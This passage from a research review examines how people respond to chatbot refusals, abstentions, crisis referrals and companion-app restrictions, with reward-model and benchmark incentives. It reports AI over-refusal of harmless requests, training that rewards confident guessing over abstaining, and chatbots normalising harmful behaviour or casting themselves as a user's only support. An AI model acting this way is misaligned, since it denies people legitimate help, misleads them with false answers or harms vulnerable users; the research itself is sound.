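Participants with a harmless motive, for whom a refusal was unjustified, were less satisfied with all three types of open refusal than those with a malicious motive. But how the chatbot refused mattered more than the participant's motive. Switching from a direct refusal to partial compliance raised satisfaction by about 2 points, while the difference between motives was at most 0.7 points.

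Zheng and colleagues instead conclude that participants with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals. They base this on individual coefficients in a regression that includes the type of reply, the motive and the assigned condition. But the type of reply and the motive together determine the condition. For example, a refusal of someone with a harmless motive is always "misaligned". The regression therefore can't separate the three effects, and its individual coefficients are misleading. Adding up the coefficients for each group avoids this problem and gives the averages in the table.

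Role-play and ready-made replies limit what the study can show about real users. The researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in their roles, and someone who spends a minute imagining that they are planning a crime may not react as a criminal would. Participants also couldn't ask for missing details. This probably made partial compliance look better than it would in real use, because a real user who wanted a detail such as a dose would soon ask for it again.

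### Whether preference is a good guide

Participants playing someone malicious also preferred a full answer. They rated their satisfaction with it at 5.4, compared with 4.1 for partial compliance and 3.1 or less for the open refusals. An assistant trained only to satisfy its users would therefore help with malicious requests too.

The questions were mild, however, covering topics such as how vaccines work, the benefits of a balanced diet and which classic jokes have lasted. The researchers had also screened the replies for harmful content. Full answers to such questions do little damage even if someone tries to misuse them, so the study doesn't show that people want chatbots to give out dangerous instructions, or that partial compliance is safe. It found that people prefer a vague reply to a refusal, but it didn't test whether vague replies keep dangerous details from people who want to misuse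 them.

Asking users directly about ethics doesn't solve the problem, because people who had just received help considered it appropriate even when their assigned purpose was bad. Participants rated how ethically appropriate each reply was, considering both its helpfulness and its possible harm. They gave full compliance 6.0, partial compliance 5.3 and direct refusals 3.6. The type of reply had an effect size of 0.22 on these ratings, while the assigned motive had one of 0.0004.

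People can value a refusal when they see the danger for themselves. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked people to rate a robot's possible responses to unsafe commands. In one scenario, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot might obey, refuse with an expression of worry, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. Across the scenarios, participants rated refusals that offered an alternative as the safest and most trustworthy.

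These participants watched somebody else give the order, and they could picture the crate falling. The participants in the chatbot study were refused an answer themselves, and it is much harder to picture how a harmless-looking question could be misused. How easily people can picture the harm may also explain why voters on Chatbot Arena judged refusals of plainly sensitive requests a little less harshly. People who are refused often know that their own purpose is innocent and see no danger that would justify the refusal.

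Users' preferences are therefore a reasonable guide to how an assistant should refuse, but they are poor evidence of when it should. They are most useful for comparing equally safe replies. If two refusals withhold the same dangerous detail, the one that people find less insulting is usually the better choice.

### What developers reward

Developers often train a model using a *reward model*, a second model that scores replies, so that the first learns to write replies that score well. If reward models score refusals differently from how users would rate them, training can push assistants towards wording that users dislike.

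Zheng and colleagues used five widely used reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, to rate the five types of reply. Partial compliance often came last among the refusals, although users liked it best. Several of the reward models ranked direct refusals first when the input included a malicious motive. The researchers also tested nine language models on questions of this kind and found that they used partial compliance less often than other ways of refusing.

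The study suggests that the reward models partly explain this behaviour. That is plausible, but the study doesn't show that these reward models were used to train any of the nine language models. A reward model's disagreement with users also isn't always a fault. When a prompt shows that a user wants to destroy evidence, there is good reason to rank a flat refusal first, whatever that user would like. The reward models' disagreement with each other is a clearer sign of a problem. For questions that looked harmful, two of them ranked full compliance first regardless of the motive, while others ranked it lower.

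OpenAI has since changed what it rewards in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. The researchers asked o3, one of those models, twice for the same information about the electrical equipment needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One question sounded like an engineering problem and the other like a request for instructions. The model answered the first in full and refused the second with a single sentence.

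*Safe-completion* training is based on the safety of the reply instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose among three responses. It answers harmless requests directly. On sensitive but permitted subjects, it gives general guidance without dangerous details. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

In the second stage, the model writes replies and receives a score for each. One reward model rates safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, and another rates helpfulness, *h*, from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

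*r* = *h* × *s*

A dangerous reply with a safety score of *s* = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A flat refusal might be perfectly safe but barely helpful, with *s* = 1 and a helpfulness score of *h* = 0.1, and would get a reward of 0.1. A safe reply that offers a good alternative might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The helpfulness score counts well-explained refusals and useful alternatives as well as direct answers, so the model can get a higher reward by doing more than declining.

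Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and also compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The second comparison is the better test, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. The experimental model with safe-completion training was safer than the other on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on other requests. On malicious requests, its safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

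Part of that last gain comes from the scoring rules. The automated grader gave a flat refusal the lowest score by definition, while a reply with a suitable alternative could get a 3. A model that switched from flat refusals to such replies would gain up to two points even if no user cared about the difference.

OpenAI also had people compare the models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. Three to five reviewers judged the replies to each prompt without seeing the company's safety rules. Of the two experimental models, they found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found GPT-5 more helpful than o3 in 56% of cases and o3 more helpful in 32%, and rated 90% of GPT-5's replies and 85% of o3's as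 safe. They also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed helpfulness and safety together.

This is good evidence that an assistant can replace flat refusals with more useful replies without becoming less safe. It is weaker evidence of how the method affects users' trust, because the reviewers judged replies to other people's requests and OpenAI was evaluating its own product.

A safe completion also isn't always the same as the partial compliance that participants liked in the chatbot study. When asked about the pyrotechnic charge, GPT-5 apologised, listed the details it wouldn't provide and explained that they could enable harm. It then pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for the equipment supplier. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, this response combines explanation with redirection. Their participants rated each of those 2.8 for satisfaction, well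 below the 4.1 for unannounced partial compliance. GPT-5's alternatives may well have been more useful than the ones in that study, but an open safe completion won't necessarily be as popular as a hidden one.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model that is going to refuse towards giving an explanation and a constructive alternative. It keeps the refusal instead of replacing it with other safe content.

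*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) presents a method for training models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The method's instructions for an AI judge include a five-point scale of refusal severity. A partial refusal with a useful alternative is rated mild, at level 2, while scolding the user or refusing even safe related requests is rated most severe, at level 5. Both ratings match the preferences of users in the experiments. But the scale rates a plain refusal with little explanation as less severe (level 3) than one that cites policy or dwells on the assistant's limits (level 4), whereas participants in the study by Wester and colleagues disliked brief, unexplained refusals most. A judge that mistakes a good reason for a mere citation of policy could teach a model to leave out explanations that users want.

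## Do people prefer a wrong answer to no answer, and does a refusal lower trust in the whole system?

When people rate responses one at a time, they are more satisfied with a false answer than with an abstention, even though they can partly tell that the answer is false. A few abstentions among many answers don't measurably change their opinion of the assistant as a whole. Their opinion falls more when the assistant fails at a task they are trying to complete, and it recovers only partly when the assistant succeeds at the next tasks.

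### Ratings of true answers, false answers and abstentions

The best evidence comes from the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, who divided 599 participants into five groups. Each participant read 18 questions on everyday subjects, such as what happens if you swallow gum, with one response to each. One group saw nine true answers and nine hallucinations. Two groups saw eight of each and two abstentions, and the other two saw seven of each and four abstentions.

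Half of the groups with abstentions saw only a statement that the system couldn't answer. The other half also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the responses in advance. To create the hallucinations, the researchers told the models to change important details of a true answer but keep it believable. For example, a true answer that lawyers can't lie for their clients became a false one that lawyers may exaggerate if it helps the case. Participants learned only at the end that some answers were deliberately false.

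The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 5. Participants did not rate the accuracy of abstentions.

| Group | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: hallucinations | Satisfaction: abstentions | Perceived accuracy: true answers | Perceived accuracy: hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
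| Two, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

Unexplained abstentions scored barely above the lowest possible rating, while hallucinations scored about 3. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy and that people may value a definite answer for its own sake.

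However, the ratings don't show that people prefer an answer they know is wrong to no answer, because the averages don't separate out satisfaction with answers that participants were sure were false. Participants rated the accuracy of hallucinations at about 3.1 on average, near the middle of the scale and less than a point below true answers. They must often have thought that a false answer was at least partly right, and it is reasonable to prefer an answer that may be right to none.

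Participants were also less inclined to favor an answer of any quality over no answer when asked in general terms. At the end, they rated their agreement with the statement that they would rather get some answer from an AI system than none, and the average was 3.0, the midpoint of the scale.

Two features of the experiment probably made abstentions look worse than they would in ordinary use. Participants rated how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer", and an abstention contains no answer. The experiment also left out obscure topics, so people would expect a modern assistant to handle the questions. To someone who asks about swallowing gum, an abstention may look more like over-refusal than an honest admission of ignorance. An assistant that abstained only on hard questions might get better ratings.

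A hallucinated answer can satisfy a user and still do harm later. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI persona made up answers to 52% of the unanswerable questions people asked it. Users accepted the false answer in more than half of those cases.

### When explanations stop helping

The experiment offers some evidence that people tire of explanations. Explaining the abstentions raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when there were four, an increase that could be due to chance. The benefit was 0.51 points larger with two abstentions than with four, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.20 to 0.81.

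Repetition is one possible cause. Participants with two abstentions saw each reason once, while those with four saw each reason twice, and a reason may sound like a stock phrase the second time. A real assistant could give a reason specific to each question, and such reasons might keep their effect for longer. Explanations probably don't help by making the assistant seem surer of its decision to abstain, since Nahar and colleagues found no reliable rise in perceived confidence.

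Abstentions lowered satisfaction even when they were explained. Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.21 in the group with two explained abstentions and 3.38 in the group with none. Replacing one true answer and one hallucination with two abstentions rated 1.91 would produce almost exactly this difference. The abstentions therefore don't seem to have lowered participants' satisfaction with the other 16 responses.

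### Opinions of the whole system

After the last question, participants rated the system as a whole, and their combined scores did not differ significantly between the five groups. The system that always answered scored 0.09 points higher on average than the systems that sometimes abstained, with a confidence interval from 0.10 points lower to 0.28 points higher. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier findings that people judged systems that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made a prediction.

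Abstentions didn't improve opinions of the system either. Participants did not rate its other answers as more accurate or more confident, though people might have inferred from the abstentions that the system was careful and trusted those answers more.

Abstaining didn't make the remaining answers more reliable in this experiment, so participants had no reason to trust them more. The researchers had replaced equal numbers of true answers and hallucinations with abstentions, leaving half of the remaining answers false in every group. Participants also weren't told which answers were false. A well-designed assistant would abstain mostly when it was likely to be wrong, which would make its remaining answers more reliable. The result suggests that people don't automatically take abstention as a sign of care, but they might learn to if they could check an assistant's answers over several weeks.

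Finding no difference in the overall scores is also limited evidence that abstentions are harmless. The confidence interval makes a large average drop unlikely, but it includes drops of up to 0.28 points, about three-tenths of a standard deviation. Participants saw only one system, could not switch to a competitor and encountered at most four abstentions in one short session. An assistant that abstained every day on questions someone needed answered for work could lose more trust.

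### People who want a definite answer

People also differ in ways the average doesn't show. Psychologists call a person's desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity the *need for cognitive closure*. Nahar and colleagues measured it by asking participants how well six statements described them, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain."

Participants with a high need for closure (one standard deviation above the average) rated the always-answering system 0.41 points higher than the systems that abstained (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.68). Those with a low need (one standard deviation below the average) rated it 0.24 points lower, though that difference could be chance. If it is real, the overall result partly reflects opposite reactions that cancel out.

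Participants rated individual abstentions about 1.9 points below answers, whatever their need for closure. People with a high need for closure differed from others only when they judged the whole system, so asking only about single responses would have missed the difference.

Participants with a high need for closure were also worse at telling true answers from hallucinations. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than hallucinations, while those with a low need rated them 0.93 points more accurate. The people who most want an assistant to answer every time seem somewhat easier to mislead. Nahar and colleagues advise developers not to lower the standard for answering to please these users, and suggest offering them fuller explanations and clearer next steps.

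### Recovery after a failure

Nahar and colleagues showed the questions in random order and asked about the whole system only once, so they couldn't track whether trust fell after an abstention and later recovered. Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, controlled when the failure happened. They had 257 people in the UK complete three tasks with a banking chatbot, such as reporting an unknown transaction or scheduling automatic payments. The chatbot followed scripts and did not use a large language model.

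About three-quarters of the participants had one task end in a *conversational breakdown*, and the rest had none. In a breakdown, the chatbot misunderstood the request, asked the person to rephrase it and then replied that it couldn't help. The result is like a capability refusal, except that the user has wasted some effort first. The breakdown happened in the first, second or third task.

After each task, participants rated how far they could rely on the chatbot for that task, and at the end, for customer service in general. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, combining the groups that had serious tasks with those that had routine ones.

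| When the breakdown happened | Trust for task 1 | Trust for task 2 | Trust for task 3 | Overall trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| First task | 1.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Second task | 5.7 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Third task | 5.6 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

A breakdown cut trust for that task almost to the minimum, but trust for the next task was about as high as if nothing had gone wrong. Følstad and colleagues call this a "bounce-back effect". Many participants described themselves as frustrated or annoyed after the breakdown, and some as relieved or reassured after the next success.

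Overall trust did not fully recover. Even after two later successes, people whose first task failed trusted the chatbot 0.9 points less at the end than people who had no failures. Overall trust was lowest when the last task failed.

Følstad and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of timing. A recent failure may be easier to remember, or each later success may restore some trust. The experiment can't separate the two, because people whose breakdown came earlier had both more time and more successes afterwards. It also ended after three tasks, so it can't show whether a longer run of successes would have fully restored overall trust.

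Participants had to complete all three tasks. A real customer might give up after a breakdown and phone the bank, and so never see the successes that could restore their trust. The researchers did not measure whether participants used such a chatbot again.

The seriousness of the task made no clear difference to how much a breakdown lowered trust, although participants had said beforehand that they were less likely to use a chatbot for serious tasks, such as dealing with an unknown transaction, than for routine ones, such as asking about interest rates. Their own money wasn't at stake, so the experiment may underestimate how strongly people react when it is.

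One breakdown by the banking chatbot lowered overall trust by 0.9 to 1.7 points on a seven-point scale, while four abstentions in the other experiment had no measurable effect. Several differences could explain this. The chatbot failed at one task in three, whereas abstentions made up at most 22% of responses. Chatbot users had to rephrase a request before the chatbot gave up, while participants in the other experiment only read questions that somebody else had chosen. The chatbot was compared with a version that completed every task, while the abstaining system was compared with one that gave false answers half the time. No study has tested which of these differences matters most.

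### Whether words can repair trust

Two experiments at the University of Strathclyde looked at what a chatbot tells users after an error. They are only indirect evidence about abstentions because they concern mistakes, not refusals. In the first, reported in *Trust Repair Strategies in Conversational Search* (Omodara, 2025), 52 people used a financial chatbot that made errors, then offered an apology, compensation or an explanation, and afterwards worked perfectly.

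Participants rated explanations the most effective response, at 4.9 out of 5, compared with 4.6 for compensation and 4.2 for apologies. Trust after the repair was also highest in the explanation group, at 4.2, compared with 3.8 after an apology and 3.4 after compensation, but these differences in trust could be due to chance.

The experiment can't show that any of the three responses restored trust, because every group received one of them and the chatbot's perfect performance afterwards could have restored trust by itself. The size of the recovery is also unclear, because the thesis gives average trust after an error as 3.9 in one analysis and between 2.0 and 2.6 in another.

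In the second experiment, 104 people rated correct and incorrect replies from a financial chatbot. Some replies acknowledged the user's feelings and others used the user's personal details. Empathetic replies scored 3.35 for trust when they were correct and 3.12 when they were wrong. Wrong replies that were personalised but not empathetic scored 2.90.

Omodara presents empathy as a way to keep trust stable when errors happen. But trust that barely falls after a chatbot gives someone false financial information is poorly calibrated. A warm but wrong answer may leave users satisfied and misinformed, whereas if the chatbot declines to answer, they at least know they need to look elsewhere.

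### Why preference data rewards guessing

Training on people's preferences can reward guessing. Nahar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks which city was the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 and gets two replies, one that wrongly names State College and one that abstains. If the user prefers the definite reply, training on that preference teaches the model to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the same problem, with reward models learning people's preference for confident, fluent answers over uncertain ones.

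On a scale where the satisfaction rating for an abstention is 0 and the rating for a true answer is 1, a hallucination would score about 0.69 in the group with two unexplained abstentions. A model trained on these ratings would do better by guessing than by abstaining, even if its guess were certain to be wrong. Explaining the abstentions lowers the score for a hallucination to 0.58, which still favours guessing.

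This is close to a worst case, because the participants could not check the answers. Raters who can look up the facts should give hallucinations lower scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on human preferences has also reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A preference for confident answers pushes models towards guessing, but other influences can outweigh it.

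### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that standard tests create a similar incentive. Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they predict that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

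Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but it often doesn't. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

They attribute this partly to scoring. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

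*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

An abstention scores 0, so guessing pays whenever there is any chance of being right. Now suppose that each wrong answer loses *c* points. The expected score of a guess becomes:

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and abstaining scores zero, guessing beats abstaining only if the probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is one point, or more than 75% sure when the penalty is three points.

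| Chance that the guess is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 1-point penalty | Expected score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. Model A abstains on the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 10 of them right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, Model B leads by 70 points to 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, Model B's 30 errors reduce its score to 40, and Model A leads.

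Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't solve the problem as long as the main tests still reward guessing, so they want developers to change how the tests that already dominate the rankings are scored. No single penalty for wrong answers would suit every use. A medical assistant should have to be much surer before it answers than one answering pub quiz questions, because a wrong dose of ibuprofen could cause harm.

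*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) shows how much a different reward can change a model's behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. The model could earn the full reward by always abstaining, but the training also penalised it for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

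Before this training, the model rarely abstained on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and only 22.3% of its answers were correct. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions, and 40.2% of its answers were correct. That is about 18 correct and 27 wrong answers per 100 questions, so the model gave slightly fewer correct answers than before but far fewer wrong ones.

Users might still like the retrained model less. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues rated their satisfaction with true answers, hallucinations and unexplained abstentions. If users rated the two models' responses the same way, average satisfaction would be about 3.2 for the original model and 2.2 for the retrained one. This assumes that the original model answered every question, and that people would rate abstentions no lower even if more than half of the responses were abstentions. A developer who relied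 on satisfaction alone would keep the original model, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

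## What do refusals do to people seeking emotional support?

A refusal can feel like rejection to someone who has been confiding in an assistant. The evidence for this comes mostly from small groups and from people upset enough to post online. Larger surveys suggest that most people want an assistant to recommend outside help in a crisis, but there is little sign that the recommendation makes them more likely to seek professional help.

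### Before, during and after a refusal

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied how such refusals unfold. In August 2025 they surveyed 53 people in the United States: 32 who used AI systems for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Their definition of a refusal includes replies that change the subject.

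Survey participants read accounts of refusals and rated the psychological effect of each on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Participants rated the long-term effects (4.07) better than the short-term effects (3.49).

These ratings can't show how often refusals do harm, because only 13 of the users had experienced such a refusal and the accounts came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly post about bad experiences. The difference between users and professionals is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small for a survey of this size.

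The interviews are more informative because they show that a refusal's effect depends on what comes before and after it. Tang and colleagues divide the experience into five phases, starting with the person's expectations. Newspaper articles and acquaintances had led some users to think of ChatGPT as a friend, and good conversations reinforced the idea. One user was angry when it refused, because they believed friends should be able to talk about everything. Professionals worried that nobody has set boundaries for these relationships, whereas therapists have developed theirs over decades. Both users and professionals wanted assistants to explain their limits before a sensitive conversation begins. One professional suggested something like the list of side effects that comes with a medicine.

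In the second phase, the trigger, users felt insulted when the system misread them. One man remarked that alcohol tired him more than it had when he was young, and the assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He began to worry about what would happen to the information he had shared, because the assistant no longer seemed to be on his side. In Lee and See's terms, this over-refusal damaged his trust in the system's purpose as well as its performance. Professionals pointed out that a clinician would first ask why someone was making a risky request. Both users and professionals proposed that the assistant ask clarifying questions before refusing, and respond more strongly only as the risk rises.

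Flat refusals made some users feel ashamed, but one regular user preferred them to an unexplained change of subject because she at least knew what had happened. Her view is a reason to be cautious about answering only part of a request without saying so, which participants liked in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Unlike those participants, someone who talks to an assistant every day may learn to recognise the evasion and trust its ordinary replies less.

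Professionals warned that a person who already feels hopeless might take a refusal to mean that not even an AI wants to help. They wanted the refusal message to acknowledge the person's feelings before redirecting them. Users preferred wording that attributed the refusal to the system's limits rather than to their own behaviour. One user proposed a "listening mode" in which people could keep writing without getting the usual replies.

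Many refusals refer the person elsewhere. A man who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided the advice had been right. A woman with a disability was wary of the US crisis line, 988, because she feared it would trace her location or that police would arrive. Another user felt he was being treated like a child when he was advised to see a doctor. Professionals generally supported referrals because they considered an AI's replies too unpredictable in a crisis, though one said that being given only a phone number could feel as if the AI were hanging up. The professionals suggested offering local services and a choice, such as between a phone line and a text line.

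Users reacted differently in the last phase, after the refusal. One came to see refusals as a sign that he was getting too worked up. Another understood the reason but still felt that nobody could help him, and a third took her questions from ChatGPT to Gemini. Professionals noted that a therapist who has to break confidentiality can try to repair the relationship afterwards, and they doubted that an assistant could. They proposed that the assistant check later whether the person had contacted anyone, or that a human service call the person back.

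### Redirection and abandonment

One reason to redirect people in a crisis is that carrying on as usual can harm them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Some 54% said a chatbot had at some point encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. The share was 67% among people who had actively thought about suicide in the past year and 44% among the rest. Respondents were recalling a whole year, and the survey can't show whether the chatbots made anyone worse.

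A person who confides in a chatbot may also have told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. In a case like this, other people can help only if something prompts the person to tell them. But if the chatbot cuts the conversation short, the person may tell no one at all.

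In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) argue that an abrupt refusal is itself harmful. Someone who has just opened up may experience a sudden switch to scripted language as abandonment, feel ashamed and become less willing to seek help anywhere. They compare such a refusal to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics forbids. They propose that the assistant instead acknowledge the person's distress, explain its limits in plain language, offer two to four safe options and help plan the next step. They illustrate their argument with one anonymised user's post, but don't test whether abrupt refusals cause this harm or whether their proposed response prevents it. The interviews by Tang and colleagues support the claim that refusals can feel like abandonment, but not the claim that they discourage people from seeking help later.

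An assistant can redirect someone without being abrupt, so the two cases conflict less than they seem to. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to a person who says they are thinking about suicide. Participants most preferred acknowledging the person and then showing crisis resources, ahead of showing the resources immediately. They disagreed about connecting the person to a human at once, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

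People at higher risk had a weaker preference for being redirected. Participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked replies that offered resources or a human contact an average of 1.30 places higher than replies that continued the conversation. The gap was 0.54 places among those who had had such thoughts and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk, so the highest-risk group was about evenly split. These preferences concern an imagined conversation and don't show which reply would keep someone safest.

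### What people do after a referral

Nearly nine in ten participants in the same survey had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support. Most of them approved of the suggestion, although the share is 98% in one passage of the paper and between 72% and 87% in another. But seeing these suggestions had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no link; 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86).

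People were more likely to contact someone they trusted if a chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). The suggestion may have encouraged them, or chatbots may make it more often to people who mention supportive friends. In 2026 OpenAI added a ChatGPT feature that connects people at risk of suicide with someone they trust. However, Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that a person in crisis might struggle to set it up.

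Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, asked 53 people about their most memorable experience of turning to AI in a mental health crisis. Afterwards, 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One participant grew frustrated with the repeated advice to call and went to sleep instead.

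This doesn't show that helplines are the wrong recommendation. Only four of the 53 people described active suicidal thoughts, so many may not have thought a helpline was meant for them. The participants had also volunteered through a mental health charity, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation, so people with worse experiences may be missing from the sample.

Referrals often go unused elsewhere too. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. Some 70% score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Referrals by human counsellors are followed more often, at least by people who have already made a call. The review *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*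 cites a study in which 42% of callers to a US crisis line followed up a referral to health care. The rate was 77% among callers already in treatment and 26% among the others.

### When the user says no

A person in distress may turn down the first suggestion of outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how 17 chatbots respond when this happens, using 2,550 scripted conversations. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then declined help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times.

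The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, but they differed widely in when they stopped. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the user first declined, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually kept recommending it all ten times the user declined. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

In the same month, however, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. The scripts by Nepal and colleagues disclosed suicidal thoughts openly, which may have made a referral more likely.

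Chatbots that stopped making referrals usually still offered to talk. After the user declined help, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies. The abrupt cut-off that Ni and Yang describe therefore wasn't these models' usual behaviour, although they were tested without the extra instructions and safety checks that consumer apps may add.

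The opposite problem was more common. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. With either approach, chatbots rarely asked what kept the user from accepting help, a step taught in suicide prevention training. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help included this question. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show whether continuing to recommend help benefits people or drives them away.

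Some assistants can also end a conversation or remind people to take a break. Researchers don't seem to have tested directly how people in distress react to either. Ending the conversation might cause the same sense of abandonment as an abrupt refusal. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people whose chatbots encouraged them to keep talking reported somewhat more reliance on AI, which is part of the case for break reminders. But the correlation is weak (0.24), and it doesn't show that a reminder would reduce reliance.

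### Companion apps that change suddenly

A new restriction can affect every conversation at once. The best-documented case is Replika, an app whose users create an AI friend or partner. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the company removed erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had joined in began replying "let's change the subject".

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 posts on Replika forums on Reddit from before and after an update that restricted the app. Posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and the negative share rose from about 25% to 38%. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts in each period. Negative posts did not rise similarly at the same time of year in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the restriction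 is the likely cause.

Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and some users looked for ways round the filter. The study didn't count cancellations, and people who post on a forum are probably more attached to the app than most users. In March 2023 the company let people who had joined before February restore their earlier companions.

A larger disruption followed in China in 2026. New rules for emotionally interactive AI took effect in July, and several providers restricted or closed companions that users had created. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts on the social network RedNote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some users kept their old accounts, hoping their companions would return. Others moved conversation records to another service or tried to rebuild the companion on their own computers. Some cancelled subscriptions,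 deleted the app or said a final goodbye.

Moving didn't always restore the relationship. One user said the transferred companion felt like someone different, while another found that theirs still remembered details of earlier conversations. The study shows the range of responses but not how common each was.

How people respond to a change in their companion may depend on whether they think it is permanent. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users who believed their companion was still there but restricted kept trying to fix it, while those who believed it had changed irreversibly tended to accept the loss. A change in tone can be enough to make someone leave. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a person who had relied on one companion for more than a year and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it. When an update made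 its replies colder and more distant, the person felt rejected and stopped using it entirely.

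## When does an interruption by an assistant cost trust?

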